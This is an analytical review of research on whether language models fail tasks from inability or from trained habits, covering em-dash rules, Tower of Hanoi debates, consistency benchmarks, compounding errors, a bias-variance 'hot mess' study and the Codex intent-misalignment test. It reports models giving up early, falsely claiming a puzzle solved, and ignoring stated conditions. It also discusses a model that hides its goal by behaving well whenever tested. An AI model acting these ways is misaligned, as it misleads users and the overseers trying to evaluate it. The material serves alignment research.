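As with the misspellings, an instruction can have a large effect and still fail, because a long reply offers many chances to break the rule. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reply has 30 places where an em dash would fit, and the instruction lowers the chance of one at each place from 30% to 2%. The reply still has a 45% chance of containing at least one, so the model seems to the user to ignore the rule about half the time.

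Training also has an advantage over a prompt because it changes the model's weights over many examples. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) compares this to people's unspoken norms, which repetition can change but argument usually can't. It says changing a model's weights is likewise a much more robust way to get a behaviour than prompting for it. The em dash fix is consistent with this. Users could always tell the model not to use em dashes, but the instruction started to work only around the release of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had promoted as better at following instructions. The goblins began to spread with the same release.

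One way to tell a habit of style from an inability is to block every token that contains an em dash while sampling the model's output. If the text stays just as fluent, the model was able to write without em dashes. Blocking tokens would not help a model that miscounts 300 letters.

### Stopping before the end

A trained preference for short replies could do more damage than a preference for certain punctuation. A model asked for a thousand lines might write fifty and add that the rest follow the same pattern. In 2025, researchers debated whether such a habit explained a well-known set of failures.

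*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. The most disputed was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player must move a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, you move the top n − 1 out of the way, move the largest, then put the others back on top of it. The shortest solution therefore takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

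The models had to write out every move, and a simulator checked the list. The team analysed 25 attempts at each size and allowed Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens. Claude was almost always right with five disks. The reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight, and with a few more disks their accuracy fell almost to zero. Putting the solution method in the prompt barely helped, although the models then only had to carry it out.

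*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by Claude Opus, argues that the models stopped because the lists were so long. It cites an attempt to repeat the experiment in which a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here." A hard limit on length can't be the explanation at eight disks, because at about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens leave room for the 4,095 moves that twelve disks need. Lawsen claims that models stop well before the limit, perhaps because they misjudge where it is.

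Lawsen also asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Nearly all the programs were correct, though there were only a few trials. This shows the models knew the method, but not that they could have carried it out move by move. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and someone who can explain long division may still make a mistake halfway through a fifty-digit example.

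The moves a model writes before it stops are a better clue, because a model that is only abbreviating should get them right. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues reported that the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. They had also kept only replies in the requested format, which should have excluded many that stopped partway with a remark about the pattern. Some models may have skipped moves without saying so, and the simulator would have counted the next move as an error. But on this evidence, most of the failures look like mistakes.

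Random errors at a constant rate don't explain the collapse either. A model that completes 31 moves 95% of the time should complete 255 moves about 66% of the time if its error rate per move stays the same. DeepSeek-R1 also did slightly worse without random sampling. At eight disks, it scored 18.2% with sampling but had already collapsed at temperature zero.

### What happened when the lists got shorter

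If models fail because they avoid writing long lists, asking for a few moves at a time should help. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Tower of Hanoi with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt gave the current position and asked for a fixed number of further moves. In ten trials at each puzzle size, the model still failed consistently at around eight disks.

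The same team retested a puzzle in which pairs of people cross a river under rules about who can be left with whom. Some of Apple's original versions had no solution, as Lawsen had pointed out, and Shojaee and colleagues later dropped them. When tested only on solvable versions, Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a four-person boat, which takes up to 200 moves. A model with a strong tendency to avoid long lists should have failed that puzzle too.

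*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tests the Tower of Hanoi one step at a time. The prompt explains the winning strategy, gives the current position and asks only for the next move and the resulting position, so there is nothing to abbreviate. With up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini got no more than 8% of its attempts wrong at any step. That error rate would ruin a long solution, but voting among several attempts at each step removes most of the errors. Meyerson and colleagues had already used a similar method to complete a million-step version without a mistake.

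Voting failed on another of Apple's puzzles, in which red and blue checkers swap ends of a board. Most steps were easy, but voting couldn't fix the few on which o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were wrong more than half the time, because they tended to repeat the same wrong answer. They usually picked a legal move and then wrote the new board incorrectly. In a long row of identical checkers, o4-mini tended to leave one out and GPT-5.2 tended to add one. This is the copying problem again, and good evidence of inability. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers but haven't tested it. If the cause is repetition, numbering should remove many of the errors.

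A single reply can contain both kinds of failure. *BeyondBench* (2025) reproduces an attempt by Qwen3-4B, a small model, at the seven-disk Tower of Hanoi. The first 22 moves were correct, but the 23rd put a larger disk on a smaller one. The output continued for 40 more lines and ended at move 63 with a claim that the puzzle was solved. Seven disks take at least 127 moves, and 63 is the minimum for six.

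The problem persisted in the next generation of models. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles, one of which was the Tower of Hanoi. Accuracy again dropped abruptly once the puzzles reached a certain size. The failures included solutions that ended too early, but also broken rules and positions that contradicted earlier ones.

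Models sometimes abbreviate, but abbreviation explains only part of the Tower of Hanoi results. To find out how large a part, an experimenter could tell the model that a program will read the list of moves and that every line matters. A model that was only saving space should then write out every move, while one that was losing track of the disks should make the same mistakes as before.

### Using a quick method when an exact one is available

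The Apple experiments contain another possible sign of habit. As the puzzles got larger, the models wrote more reasoning until about the size at which they began to fail. Beyond that they wrote less, although most were far below their token limits. The drop was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude.

Training could produce this pattern if it rewards a correct final answer and slightly penalizes length. On puzzles that the model almost never solves, long and short attempts both fail, but the short ones are penalized less, so training would favour giving up early. Shojaee and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they found that the models still failed the largest puzzles when given extra computing power for repeated attempts, so low effort probably isn't the main reason for the failures.

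On other tasks, writing out the steps helps a lot. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of common words, each with a number. The models then received words from the list and had to keep a running total of their numbers. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't handle four words when it had to answer directly. R1, the version that reasons first, handled more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. As in Dai and Fan's running-total test, the steps are distinct, so a model can keep its place.

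A model that answers such a question without writing out its steps therefore loses a lot of accuracy. But the experimenters decided whether each model could write out its steps, so the results don't show how often a model would skip them if given the choice. The experiments on tools have the same limitation. Shojaee and colleagues ruled tools out because they wanted to study reasoning, Pushkin and Abbé also ruled them out, and Lawsen asked for a program directly. Comparing the puzzle results with Lawsen's shows how much code can help, but not whether a model would use it without being asked.

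For a more direct test, an experimenter could give the model a code tool without mentioning it and record how often the model uses it. The experimenter would then repeat the test with one added sentence telling the model to run code. If accuracy rises sharply, the model had the ability but chose a poor method. If the model writes faulty code or misreads the result, it lacks the ability.

*Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) comes close to such a test for written reasoning. It studies models trained on a mix of examples, some that went straight to the answer and others that went back to check and correct earlier steps. The models were poor at choosing between the two methods. They rechecked factual answers when this made the answers worse, and they failed to recheck arithmetic with altered rules when it would have helped. Their choice depended more on irrelevant details of wording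 than on the structure of the problem.

Changing the first word of the reasoning, for example from "Let" to "To", could change its length, its structure and whether the answer was right. This is hard to explain as inability, because the same model, given the same question, used a better method after a one-word change.

### Noting a condition and then ignoring it

Some models state a condition correctly in their reasoning and then solve a different problem. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) includes an altered version of the puzzle that introduced the Fibonacci numbers, in which a pair of rabbits keeps breeding. In the new version the rabbits are permanently infertile, so their number never changes. A reasoning model concluded that this was too trivial to be the intended meaning, assumed the rabbits were only temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual growth.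 Another prompt included an explicit statement that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, which a model treated as a typing error.

Jang and colleagues wrote 84 mathematics questions and 80 puzzles of this kind. To separate misreading from overriding, they had another language model judge from the first 15 paragraphs of each answer whether the answering model had read the altered condition correctly. They calculated accuracy using only the answers that passed this check. The table shows accuracy on the puzzles, in percent.

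| Model | Recognized the condition, reasoning off | Recognized the condition, reasoning on | Correct if recognized, reasoning off | Correct if recognized, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84.2 | 96.3 | 74.3 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 86.2 | 97.4 | 74.2 | 38.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 (off) and R1 (on) | 80.0 | 97.3 | 66.2 | 51.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.3 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.1 | 94.1 | 70.1 | 69.4 |

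With reasoning on, the two Qwen models recognized the condition more often but were only about half as likely to act on it. Each model uses the same network with reasoning on or off, so the drop can't be explained by an inability to solve the altered puzzles. Gemini hardly changed, which suggests that long reasoning doesn't have to cause this problem.

The measure is imperfect because a model can repeat a condition without working out what follows from it, and the judge might still count the condition as understood. The familiar puzzle presumably comes from pretraining, as it did with the altered riddles. Post-training seems to add a habit of looking for a harder problem than the one on the page. Jang and colleagues found that models reinterpreted simple conditions, suspected typing errors, or paid attention to only part of the instructions, but the researchers didn't identify which part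 of training was responsible.

They also tried to correct the habit in Qwen3-32B by telling the model, in an extra sentence, that the question contained no errors and that it should follow the instructions as written. They tested this on the altered questions from a mathematics competition. Among answers that recognized the condition, accuracy rose from 33% to between 38% and 45%, depending on the wording, and the smaller gains were within the margin of error.

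Cutting the reasoning off after 2,000 tokens worked better, raising accuracy to 54%, so the model could follow the condition in many of the cases where it normally didn't. But the same cut lowered its accuracy on the original competition questions from 75% to 31%, because those questions need long reasoning.

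## Tasks a model can do but does not do every time

The Qwen3 models that often ignored a stated condition followed it in other answers, so they could follow it but not reliably. Kelly and colleagues, at Google, built Humanity's First Exam to measure this kind of inconsistency on simple questions. Its 544 prompts form 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants that need the same skill but change details such as the names or the picture. In one prompt, the model must give the colour of the third letter of each word on a pictured neon sign. In another, it must count the coffee mugs in the foreground that have no steam rising from them.

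### How the choice of questions affects the scores

Kelly and colleagues wanted questions that models get wrong and people find easy. They collected failures that users had posted on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and they applied a similar rule to the variants. Four people then tried each original prompt with pen and paper. The team dropped the prompts that fewer than three people solved, then removed many more prompt families for ambiguous questions, unclear pictures or other flaws.

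The scores therefore don't show how often models fail at simple requests in general. Some prompts may also have qualified because of one chance error. If each of the five models had a 2% chance of error on each try, their 20 tries at a prompt would include at least one error about a third of the time. However, 16 of the 18 models in the main results came out after the team finished collecting questions, so the team didn't choose the questions to defeat those models.

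The selection also raised people's scores. A single person was right 80.3% of the time before the team removed the harder prompts, and 90.8% of the time on the original prompts in the final test. Under the selection rule, the second figure couldn't be lower than 75%. The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try across all 544 prompts, so they did better than a typical person even though the selection favoured people.

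Nobody has measured how consistent people are on this test, because each person answered a prompt only once and never saw its variants. Someone with a 90.8% chance of getting each answer right would get 16 in a row only about 21% of the time if the errors were independent. But a person's errors would probably cluster on certain questions, as the models' errors do.

### Being right once and being right every time

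Each model answered every prompt six times. Suppose that c of the six answers were right, and that someone draws k of the six at random. The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of the k answers is right, and pass^k is the probability that all of them are:

pass@k = 1 − C(6 − c, k) / C(6, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(6, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If a model got five of six answers right, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six. All 15 include a right answer, so pass@4 is still 100%. Only five leave out the wrong answer, so the one mistake lowers pass^4 from 100% to 33%.

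To score a family of four prompts, Kelly and colleagues multiply the prompts' pass^4 scores, which estimates the chance that all 16 answers are right. The five best models averaged 85.8% on this measure, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Rare failures can lower this score substantially. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer only 1.6% of the time, but these refusals alone lowered its score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

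A model that is right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time (0.97^16) if its errors were independent. The observed 86% is much higher, so the errors must cluster. If a model instead always failed 3% of the prompts and always passed the rest, it would pass all four prompts in a family about 89% of the time (0.97^4), close to the observed figure. Most of the best models' errors therefore seem to come from a few prompts that they get wrong nearly every time.

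The errors cluster much less within families. When one of the top 12 models made any mistake in a family, it usually made mistakes on just one prompt and got the other three right all six times. Models from different companies often failed the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models made mistakes on the same prompt. Of the 108 answers to that prompt, 78 were wrong, compared with 11 wrong answers in total on the other three. It is much more likely that this prompt is hard for current models, or has a flaw the team missed, than that 15 models share an aim that applies to it but not to the other three.

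Kelly and colleagues conclude that inability rarely explains why leading models fail simple tasks, since the top models solved nearly every task family at least once. This standard is lenient, because one right answer in 16, on any of the four prompts, counts as solving a family. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall on the strict measure came from prompts that a model got wrong all six times. But six failures don't prove inability, since a model that is right one time in ten will fail six times in a row 53% of the time.

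### What extra reasoning improves

The table shows how three models did with little reasoning and with the most reasoning that the team tested, in percent.

| Model and reasoning setting | Right on one try | Right at least once in four | Right four times in four | All 16 right in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra, low | 94.9 | 97.9 | 90.7 | 74.3 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, highest | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
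| Claude Sonnet 5.5, low | 79.3 | 86.4 | 71.4 | 35.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, highest | 91.7 | 94.5 | 89.2 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, low | 96.9 | 97.6 | 96.0 | 86.8 |
| Gemini 4 Neon, highest | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 85.8 |

For GPT-6.2 Astra, reasoning removed nearly all the inconsistency but didn't increase the share of prompts that the model could solve at least once in four tries. At the highest setting, the model failed about 2% of the prompts almost every time and passed almost all the others every time, so asking it repeatedly and taking the most common answer would hardly help. Claude Sonnet 5.5 became more consistent and solved prompts that it had rarely or never solved before. Gemini 4 Neon didn't improve, perhaps because its low setting already used several hundred reasoning tokens per answer.

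Reasoning helps much less with pictures. It greatly improved Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency on mathematical and symbolic questions, but raised its strict score on visual questions by only 3 points. If the model misreads a picture, its written reasoning probably starts from the same mistake.

Visual errors are also the most common kind, making up about 73% of wrong answers, although only 58% of the prompts include an image. Models mostly misjudged a position, direction or path, or miscounted objects. These shares are approximate because a language model sorted the errors by cause, but another model agreed with it in 84% of cases. People, by contrast, did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematical and symbolic tasks (76%) on the full set of candidate questions.

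Models made few errors on simple text procedures, and the smallest models made nearly all of them. In 42 of these 132 errors, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer, so the mistake must have happened in the last step.

### Small errors in long outputs

Most questions in Humanity's First Exam have short answers, so small errors have less chance to compound than they do when a model copies a long text. A model with 99% accuracy per letter has only about a 5% chance of copying 300 letters without an error (0.99^300). It would need about 99.77% accuracy per letter to succeed half the time.

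Sinha and colleagues turn this calculation around to find how long a task a model can complete. If each step succeeds with probability p, the model completes H steps without a mistake with probability s when

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

If the model gets each step right with probability p = 0.99, its chance of completing a task falls to about half at 69 steps. With p = 0.999, that happens at 693 steps. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success.

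The formula assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent and that the model can't recover from a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats it only as a baseline, because many real tasks allow recovery and because one error can make another more or less likely. Recovery is impossible in exact copying, since a wrong letter stays in the output.

A constant chance of error at each step would also make accuracy decline gradually. The task would have to become about seven times longer for the chance of success to fall from 80% to 20%. Accuracy at counting drops far more suddenly, so a small constant error rate can't explain it.

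### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Error rates often rise as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues studied this with their running-total task, giving the model one word per turn and no chance to reason. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant 99% success rate on each turn would have given it an 86% chance.

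Part of the reason could be that the conversation gets longer, but models might also be influenced by their own earlier mistakes. To separate these explanations, the researchers edited the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong, then tested the model on turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, so an old mistake didn't automatically make later answers wrong.

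With no mistakes in the history, the largest models were still nearly perfect on turn 100. The more mistakes the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Sinha and colleagues call this effect self-conditioning. It makes sense for a network that learned to predict how a text continues, because after many wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation. A model's earlier errors influence it the same way worked examples in a prompt do.

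Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on didn't have this problem even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier answers from the conversation also helped models that couldn't reason.

A wrong value can also persist. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a ledger of 400 records, one at a time, with reasoning off. For each record, the model had to perform a few easy operations and write how many records it had processed. It made no counting errors in 20 runs (8,000 lines). Serval then changed one of the model's earlier lines so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before each later message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in every run.

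The model apparently continued from the last number in the conversation instead of recounting the records, which makes its count easy to disrupt. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs but still processed the current record almost as well as before.

Models can also keep applying a rule correctly after losing their place. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) tested open models on working through long documents line by line without writing out their reasoning, for example by sorting the identifiers on each line. Average accuracy fell by 62.8% between the shortest and longest documents. On the longest, removing the line numbers cut sorting accuracy by about two-thirds. Some of that drop comes from the scoring, because skipping one line makes every later line count as wrong. The models often sorted the identifiers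 correctly but took them from the wrong line.

Results from AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, are less clear:

- *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that the accuracy of individual steps fell from 58% in the first third of a long task to 44% in the last third. Later steps may also have been harder.
- *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026) tests simple arithmetic procedures. Accuracy fell by about 43 percentage points between 5 and 95 steps, and models hardly ever corrected a wrong answer.
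- *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that agents fail faster on long tasks than independent errors would predict. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks and 22.2% of tasks about four times as long, where a constant error rate predicts 33%. But the average for ten models fell from 76.3% to only 50.5%, a smaller drop than a constant rate would suggest.
- *When to Intervene?* (2026) finds that agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors in a task after recovering from an earlier one. When the two errors were of the same type, this rose to 76%. Earlier mistakes can therefore be useful if the agent has seen how to fix them.

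Most of these studies observe errors that happened naturally. As *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out, a difficult task could cause both the early errors and the late ones. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by deliberately inserting errors, so their experiment is the best evidence that mistakes cause more mistakes.

### Separating repeated errors from random ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use a standard statistical formula to separate errors that repeat from errors that vary:

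error = bias² + variance

Suppose a model has to count 100 items. If it always answers 90, its average squared error is 100. All of this error is bias, because the answers are 10 too low and never vary. If it answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half, the average squared error is also 100, but all of it is variance, because the average answer is correct. If it answers 90 half the time and 100 the other half, the average answer is 95, and bias and variance each contribute 25 to the average squared error.

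Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as variance divided by total error. In these examples it is 0, 1 and 0.5. Incoherence measures how much of a model's error changes from one try to the next, not how often the model fails, so a very accurate model can still be highly incoherent.

For multiple-choice questions, the researchers apply the same idea to probabilities. They combine the model's probabilities from many tries into an average set. Bias is the distance from this average to the correct answer, and variance is the typical distance from the average to a single try. (The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two sets of probabilities.)

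The team collected at least 30 answers to most questions from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included difficult science questions, general knowledge, repairing real software and questions about AI safety, all of which are harder than copying a string. For the science and general-knowledge questions, the team also varied the worked examples in the prompt, so the variance in those answers comes from both the change in examples and random sampling.

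The clearest result was that incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions on every task. Longer reasoning often means a harder question, so the team also compared answers to the same question. The longer half was more incoherent than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate. But deliberately giving models more room to reason slightly lowered incoherence in every model except Claude Sonnet 4.

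Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions, but on the hardest questions incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though that trend was noisy. The team also trained small transformers to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

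Humanity's First Exam, another set of easy questions, shows the same pattern. The small model GPT-6 Luna answered correctly 74.8% of the time on one try and 85.4% of the time at least once in four tries, which means many of its errors did not occur on every try. The stronger GPT-6.2 Astra, at its highest setting, made far fewer errors, and its two figures were almost equal, so the errors it did make mostly recurred.

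Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. Voting therefore corrects many slips but can't fix a step that a model usually gets wrong. An agent often can't use voting, because it can't undo an action and try again.

### Would a hidden goal show up?

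Hägele and colleagues argue that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the results don't support this. Under Hägele and colleagues' definition, a broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent, and a model with tiny errors could be highly incoherent yet very good at pursuing a goal that people don't want. RobertM also points out that bias can come from a lack of ability rather than from what a model is inclined to do.

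The most important disagreement is about a model that hides its goal. RobertM thinks the paper rules this out by assumption. One of the paper's authors replied under RobertM's essay that such a model would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome people didn't want.

That is true only if the model pursues its goal during the test. A model that behaves well whenever someone tests it produces no errors to divide into bias and variance. If it also makes ordinary mistakes, those may well be random, and the model would look harmless but unreliable. RobertM's worry is therefore justified for a model that can recognize a test. In its revised summary of the paper, the team accepts that the method reveals little about hidden objectives, because measuring bias requires a known right answer.

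High variance doesn't rule out a goal either. One commenter noted that the best strategy in some games is to act randomly. A good poker player varies when to bluff so that opponents can't predict it, and this measure could count that as incoherence.

The team also agreed that the word "coherence" had misled readers, and one member suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The result is easier to accept under that name. When models fail on long tasks, they tend to fail in different ways on different tries.

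Even this may reflect the questions more than the models. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a short plausible argument can justify only a few of the possible answers, while a longer one can justify more. Longer reasoning would then lead to more varied answers whichever model wrote it. Comparing long and short answers to the same question doesn't remove this problem.

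### What the pattern of errors says about aims

Errors that go in one direction don't by themselves show that a model has a wrong aim. We would expect them if the model consistently pursued one, such as keeping its answers short, but a fixed defect in the network would cause them too. Gemini 3.7 Flash's miscounts, which were usually exactly 100 too low, seem to come from such a defect, since it's hard to think of an aim they would serve.

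Scattered errors are just as ambiguous, because someone who aims at the centre of a dartboard but throws badly will also miss in every direction. But repeating a task rules out some explanations. If a model copies a string correctly in five tries out of six, it has a procedure that can work on that string, and it can't be following a fixed aim that reliably prevents a correct copy.

Changing the conditions of a task can reveal more than repeating it. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* proposes tests to find out why an agent failed. If repeating the relevant information just before the decision fixes the error, the agent had lost track of that information. If telling the agent to look for more information first fixes it, the agent had failed to seek something it needed. Only errors that persist after both changes would suggest a problem with the agent's values, and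 even those could come from a lack of ability. Serval's reminder works like the first test. The model went back to the right count as soon as it saw the true number, so it had been applying the rule correctly to a wrong number.

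## Telling a model that cannot from one that is not trying

In a widely used definition from *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, whether or not it succeeds. He called this property intent alignment on the podcast AXRP (2021).

An aligned system can make mistakes. In Christiano's example, an assistant buys apples because it thinks the person it works for likes them, when that person prefers oranges. The assistant is wrong but still aligned, and learning more about the person's tastes would make it more useful, but not more aligned.

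By Christiano's definition, a model that returns the wrong string may still be perfectly aligned if it was trying to copy. But it's hard to say what "trying" means for a neural network, and he calls the definition "extremely imprecise". He thinks it's a mistake to say that a network is trying to do whatever its training rewarded, because evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet people aren't aiming at that in most of what they do.

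Christiano considers "what the person wants" even harder to define than "trying". Simple copying and counting tasks mostly avoid that harder problem because the instruction leaves little doubt about the output the user wants, but they don't help define "trying".

### The test in the Codex paper

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a family of OpenAI models trained on public code. The team replaced the question of what a model is trying to do with two questions about what it can do. They wanted to detect problems that would persist, and might get worse, as models became more capable.

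"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code," the paper that introduced Codex, leaves open whether a transformer has intentions at all. But it suggests that Codex is better described as trying to continue code the way its training data would than as trying to help the user. If so, we would expect Codex to follow buggy code with more buggy code, even when it could write something better.

Their test concerns cases where a model gives output B although the user would prefer output A. The model is intent misaligned if both of these are true:

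- It is capable of giving A instead.
- It is capable of telling situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

A model can be "capable" of something it doesn't normally do. A researcher can demonstrate such an ability by changing the prompt, fine-tuning the model on much less data than it saw in pretraining, or editing the network directly, as long as the method doesn't itself add the ability. The researcher can also show that the model does well on another task that requires the same ability.

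This last kind of evidence is the weakest. It's hard to tell from the outside whether a task requires a particular ability, since the model may have found another way to do it. A network may also compute something that it can't put into its reply. Ait Hou and colleagues' probe recovered the right count from models that had answered wrongly, which showed that the information was present but didn't show that the models could report it.

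The test gives sufficient conditions for misalignment, so a model that doesn't meet them may still be misaligned. For example, a model with the goal of spoiling every copy would not meet them if it were also unable to copy.

To try the test, Chen and colleagues used programming problems that each came with a short description of a function and a program to check the answer. For 30 of the problems, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that was off by one. Codex models of different sizes then attempted 158 problems. Each prompt included three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. Some prompts also told the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

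The models wrote worse code when the prompt contained buggy examples, and the gap was larger for larger models. Telling the models to write correct code helped only a little. Even with no examples in the prompt, they did worse than they were capable of.

Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex was misaligned. The models' results with correct examples showed that they could write better code. The evidence that they could tell when the user wanted correct code is weaker, because the team assumed, without testing, that a model could easily learn to detect the instruction.

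Chen and colleagues' main worry was that the result might reflect a lack of robustness, meaning that the buggy examples were so unusual that the model could not write good code after seeing them. They thought this unlikely, because public code is full of bugs like the ones they had inserted. Later evidence supports them. When Sinha and colleagues put wrong answers into a conversation, models made more mistakes afterwards, as we would expect if the models were continuing a pattern.

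The growth of the gap with model size is limited evidence about its cause. On the standard version of the test, a Codex model with 300 million parameters solved 13.2% of the problems in one try, and one with 12 billion solved 28.8%. The small model's accuracy had much less room to fall, so its gap would probably have been smaller whatever the cause.

### Applying the test to copying and counting

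Elizabeth Barnes, one of the paper's authors, also proposed turning the test into a regular measurement. Human labellers would use a list of what models can and can't do to mark replies that were obviously worse than the model could have given. According to the draft list, for example, the largest models could probably repeat parts of the prompt word for word but probably couldn't do mental arithmetic with more than a few digits.

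A labeller using that list would count any wrong copy as a sign of misalignment. But the copying experiments of 2026 show that models can reliably copy only some strings. Guo and colleagues found that models which copied random letters accurately failed on repeated ones, and Wen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B still couldn't copy lopsided strings reliably after fine-tuning. Their proof that a two-layer transformer can copy shows only that suitable weights exist, not that Qwen3-8B has them.

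Whether a wrong copy of 300 b's counts as misalignment therefore depends on how we describe the task:

- If the task is "copy text from the prompt", the model can do it, so the error counts.
- If the task is "copy a long run of one letter", nobody may have shown that the model can do it, so the error doesn't count.
- If the task is "write exactly these 300 b's", fine-tuning on that one answer would probably work, so the error counts again.

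The narrowest description would invalidate the test, because fine-tuning would teach the model an answer instead of bringing out an ability. But the test doesn't specify how broad a description should be. It would be reasonable to group strings that should be equally hard for the network, such as those with the same length and amount of repetition. An error would then count only if the model could copy most of the other strings in the group.

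The table applies the test to several failures of language models.

| Failure | Can the model give the wanted output? | Can it tell which output is wanted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscopying long lopsided strings (Qwen3-8B) | Not shown, even after fine-tuning | Very probably | Misalignment not shown |
| Miscounting 3 to 15 items (two Qwen models) | Sometimes: changing one component corrected 20% to 25% of certain errors | Very probably | Misaligned for the errors that this corrects |
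| Solving a familiar puzzle instead of the altered one (Qwen3-32B) | Often, with reasoning off | Usually | Misaligned in many cases |
| Using em dashes after the user forbids them (ChatGPT) | Almost certainly | Very probably | Misaligned |

The test accepts direct edits to a model, such as changing a component, as evidence of ability, so it classifies some simple miscounts as intent misalignment. Yet few people would say that a network has the wrong intentions because it computes the right count but fails to output it. The test establishes only that a model had the ability and the information to do what the user wanted and didn't do it, not that the model was aiming at something else.

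The test also doesn't specify how often a model must succeed to count as capable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a task as feasible only if the probability of success is above a chosen threshold. If a model fails all 128 attempts, we can be 95% confident that its true success rate is below about 2.3%.

A single pass rate can hide the difference between losing an ability and using it unreliably. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates the two with a floor, the share of tasks a model solves on every attempt, and a ceiling, the share it solves at least once. In its example, an imaginary model solves nine of ten tasks on all four attempts and never solves the tenth, so both measures are 90%. If the model then solves six tasks every time and never solves the other four, both fall to 60%, because it has lost the ability to do three tasks. If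 it instead solves nine tasks on some attempts but none on all four, the floor falls to 0% and the ceiling stays at 90%. A lenient version of the Codex test would count every error on those nine tasks as misalignment, even if the errors were random slips.

### What a model would do if it tried

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose that a model can do something when there is some set of conditions under which it would reliably succeed if it tried. The conditions include the wording of the prompt and the method of choosing tokens.

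A single success doesn't show that a model can do a task, because a program that printed random tokens would occasionally answer any question correctly. Repeated success can also mislead. Harding and Sharadin imagine a man who correctly sorts Ming vases from forgeries because he has seen them all before and memorized the labels. His success doesn't show that he can detect forgeries he hasn't seen.

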